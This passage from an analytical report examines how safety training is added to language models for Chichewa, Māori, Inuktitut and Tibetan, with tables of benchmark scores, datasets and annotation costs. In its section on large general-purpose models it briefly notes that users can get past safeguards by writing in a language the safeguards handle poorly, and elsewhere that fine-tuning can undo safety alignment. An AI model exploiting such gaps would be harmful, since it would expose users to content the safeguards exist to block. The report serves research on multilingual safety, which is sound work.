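| Chichewa, before merging | 54.4 | 60.6 | 4.26 |
| Chichewa, merged | 70.6 | 86.5 | 0.85 |
| Māori, before merging | 58.2 | 60.1 | 4.36 |
| Māori, merged | 69.3 | 86.5 | 0.85 |

The models did much worse before merging, but they came from the base version, which never had Google's safety training, so this doesn't show that learning Chichewa or Māori erased any of it. Google had given that training to a separate copy, and merging combined the two. Different companies therefore developed language and safety in parallel, using separate copies of one model, which is neither joint training nor a simple sequence.

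Zamir and colleagues say the merged models closely match Google's. The larger models do match closely on the first two tests, but all the merged models scored about four times as high for toxicity as Google's model of the same size. The smaller Chichewa model also lost five points on BBQ.

None of the tests measured whether the models refuse harmful requests, and none was in Chichewa or Māori. The team acknowledge this limit and write that merging "is unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own". They call for new safety data that covers harmful requests, bias and toxicity separately, some of it written by the communities themselves. They also suggest guard models for single languages or small language families. They cite a warning from the developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, that later training can undo safety alignment, which is a reason to choose pretraining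 data carefully.

They released the models anyway. A Chichewa test would probably not have been hard to arrange, since they had already paid professionals to translate a general-knowledge exam into Chichewa, Māori and Inuktitut, and the 315 requests in MultiJail are mostly shorter than four-option exam questions. Finding Chichewa speakers to judge the answers would have been the larger expense.

### Inuktitut through a translator

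For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada with very little text, safety training came first. Zamir and colleagues put a translation system in front of an existing model that already had safety training in English. A developer can replace that model with a safer one without collecting more Inuktitut text.

The translator determines how much of that safety an Inuktitut speaker gets. The team trained its translator on parliamentary records, news articles and children's books, partly with data from the Government of Nunavut. Translating exam questions into English raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 11.5, though both still did worse than on the original English questions. Parliamentary records and children's books contain few of the words people use in threats, so exam accuracy may overstate how well the system handles harmful requests.

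### A Tibetan dataset with safety data included

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) planned for safety from the start. The Tibetan Foundation Dataset they describe in *TFD* supplies data for every stage of training.

| Stage | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text, including literature, law, religion and medicine | Over 11 billion tokens |
| Instruction tuning | General requests and answers | 42,676 examples |
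| Instruction tuning | Safety requests and answers | 38,156 examples |
| Preference training | Answers compared for safety and responsibility | 2,000 examples |
| Preference training | Answers compared for helpfulness or harmlessness | 47,411 examples |
| Reasoning | Problems with worked solutions | 40,121 examples |

Sun-Shine 1.0 starts from Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on all but the reasoning data. It first learned the language from the general text, then trained on the general and safety examples together in one round of instruction tuning, and finally went through DPO on the preference data. Safety examples made up 47% of the instruction data, compared with about 3% in the Aya team's mixture.

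The smaller preference set ranks a refusal with constructive advice above a bare refusal, and both above an answer that helps with the harm. This could teach a model to give a distressed person more than a stock phrase. But Huang and colleagues did not measure false refusals, so the effect of this much safety data on ordinary requests is unknown.

Nearly all the work went into the translations. Two Tibetan language specialists and five annotators compared drafts from Google Translate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They approved 11.5% of Google's drafts and 28.7% of Claude's. The approval rate rose to 82% after one round of human correction and 100% after a second, though the 100% means little because the experts had the final say on every item. A developer who trained on the raw drafts would have used mostly text that the experts rejected.

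The annotators agreed slightly less often on safety examples than on general ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous requests near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Safety examples therefore need more discussion, and so more time, than the same number of general ones.

The Sun-Shine 1.0 team's choices about language may leave gaps in safety. The team kept traditional grammar wherever possible and tried to limit the influence of contemporary culture. The model beat DeepSeek-R1 on the two parts of a translation exam that stress ancient Tibetan (63 to 59 and 61 to 56), but lost by a wide margin on the two parts about modern Tibetan (44 to 67 and 42 to 66). People write threats and insults in modern Tibetan, often in dialects that the dataset also covers thinly. The safety requests come from existing English and Chinese collections, so the experts could adapt the wording to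 Tibetan culture but started from other people's lists of harms.

### How safe the Tibetan model is

*Ti-SafetyBench*, the safety test for Sun-Shine 1.0, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Tibetan. *TLUE* (2025), which introduced the test, reports that most general-purpose models scored below the 36.7% expected from random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 58.5%. Models that scored below chance probably often failed to give a valid choice, which is more a problem of language than of safety.

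Huang and colleagues report that Sun-Shine 1.0 excelled on illegal activities, offensiveness, bias and mental health, and attribute this directly to their safety data. That is plausible, but they did not train a version without the safety data, and the extra Tibetan text alone could have raised the scores by helping the model understand the questions. The test's seven categories also match almost exactly seven of the eight topics in the everyday safety examples used for training, so the model may do less well on other harms. In the test, the model chooses the safest of several answers, which is different from refusing a real request. The results support the claim that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to recognise safe answers in Tibetan, but they do not show how often it gives unsafe responses.

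The team did not always use its Tibetan safety data. For Sun-Shine 2.0, a later set of models based on Qwen3, Huang and colleagues describe fine-tuning on the reasoning problems, with no safety or preference stage, and report results only for exams and translation. The existing Tibetan safety examples would have taken little work to add. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 for safety, but other experiments have found that fine-tuning can weaken such training.

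### Large general-purpose models

The largest developers train one model for many languages at once. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes pretraining on web pages and other data, followed by post-training to make the model behave according to the company's written values. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but after training, Fable is given additional safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. If safeguards like these handle Hausa less well than the model does, users can get past them by writing in Hausa.

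Anthropic states in the card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and reports two exam-style tests in a separate section on multilingual performance. The card's summary of safety results covers the model as a whole. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website reduced the problem. Someone deciding whether to offer the model to Yoruba speakers would need the rates for Yoruba, so these overall results are of little help.

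Any such test also has to be quick to repeat. Anthropic announced the next version in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, ten weeks after the date of the earlier card. Speakers can write the requests once, but someone has to judge new answers for each version. At that pace, a developer covering dozens of languages will probably rely on automated judges for most answers, even though these judges are weak in lower-resource languages.

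Some safety work comes before a model learns any language. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of multilingual text that the company filtered for quality and safety. Filtering removes harmful text but does not teach a model to refuse. It can also be weaker in some languages than in others, because removing harmful text in Tajik, for example, requires a filter that can detect harm in Tajik.

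The summary shows that a data disclosure rule can reveal little about safety. Developers report the size of their training data in broad ranges, and the top range for text begins at 10 trillion tokens. All the Tajik in FineWeb2 would be around 0.01% of that. Even an exact count would not show how the model handles a harmful request in Tajik. A rule would have to require test results for each language to show this. Local law could help define the content of these tests. *ML-Bench* (Lemofouet et al., 2026) bases its safety tests in 14 languages on regional regulations.

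### What it costs

The Tibetan project shows that a small team can prepare language and safety data together. The same seven people handled both, using the same method, and Huang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a server with four GPUs. But the data took nearly three years to prepare. They paid annotators $28 an hour and do not report the total hours or the share spent on safety.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose that checking and correcting one translated safety example takes five minutes in total, paid at the Tibetan team's rate.

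| Set | Examples | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test the size of MultiJail | 315 | 26 | $735 |
| The Aya team's safety requests for one language | 1,360 | 113 | $3,200 |
| The Tibetan safety examples | 38,156 | 3,180 | $89,000 |

The real figures could be several times higher, because the Tibetan team compared two drafts of each example and then reviewed the better one twice. Judging a model's answers would also add to the cost of a test. Even so, a test costs a small fraction of what a large training set does, so a developer who cannot afford safety data like the Tibetan team's may still be able to afford a safety test.

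Neither the Tibetan team nor the Chichewa team reports what the same work would cost if a developer did the safety part later, so the saving from recruiting speakers only once is unknown.

### Why comparing projects does not settle the order

The Tibetan and Chichewa models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of when safety work began.

| | Chichewa | Tibetan (Sun-Shine 1.0) |
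|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 |
| Text for continued pretraining | 433 million tokens, a third of them English | Over 11 billion tokens |
| Dedicated safety data in the language | None listed | 38,156 examples, plus preference data |
| Source of safety training | Merging with Google's chat model | Instruction tuning and DPO |
| Published safety tests | Bias and toxicity, in English | Multiple choice, in Tibetan |

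The Chichewa team list no safety data in Chichewa at any stage, so their results cannot show whether using it early would have helped.

The Tibetan dataset that Huang and colleagues released contains everything needed for a fair comparison. To test whether worked solutions help a model reason, they trained copies of one small Qwen model on different data with the same total number of tokens. A team could use the same design to test the timing of safety examples, adding them during continued pretraining in one copy, during instruction tuning in a second and after instruction tuning in a third. Tibetan speakers would then judge how all three respond to the same harmful and harmless requests.
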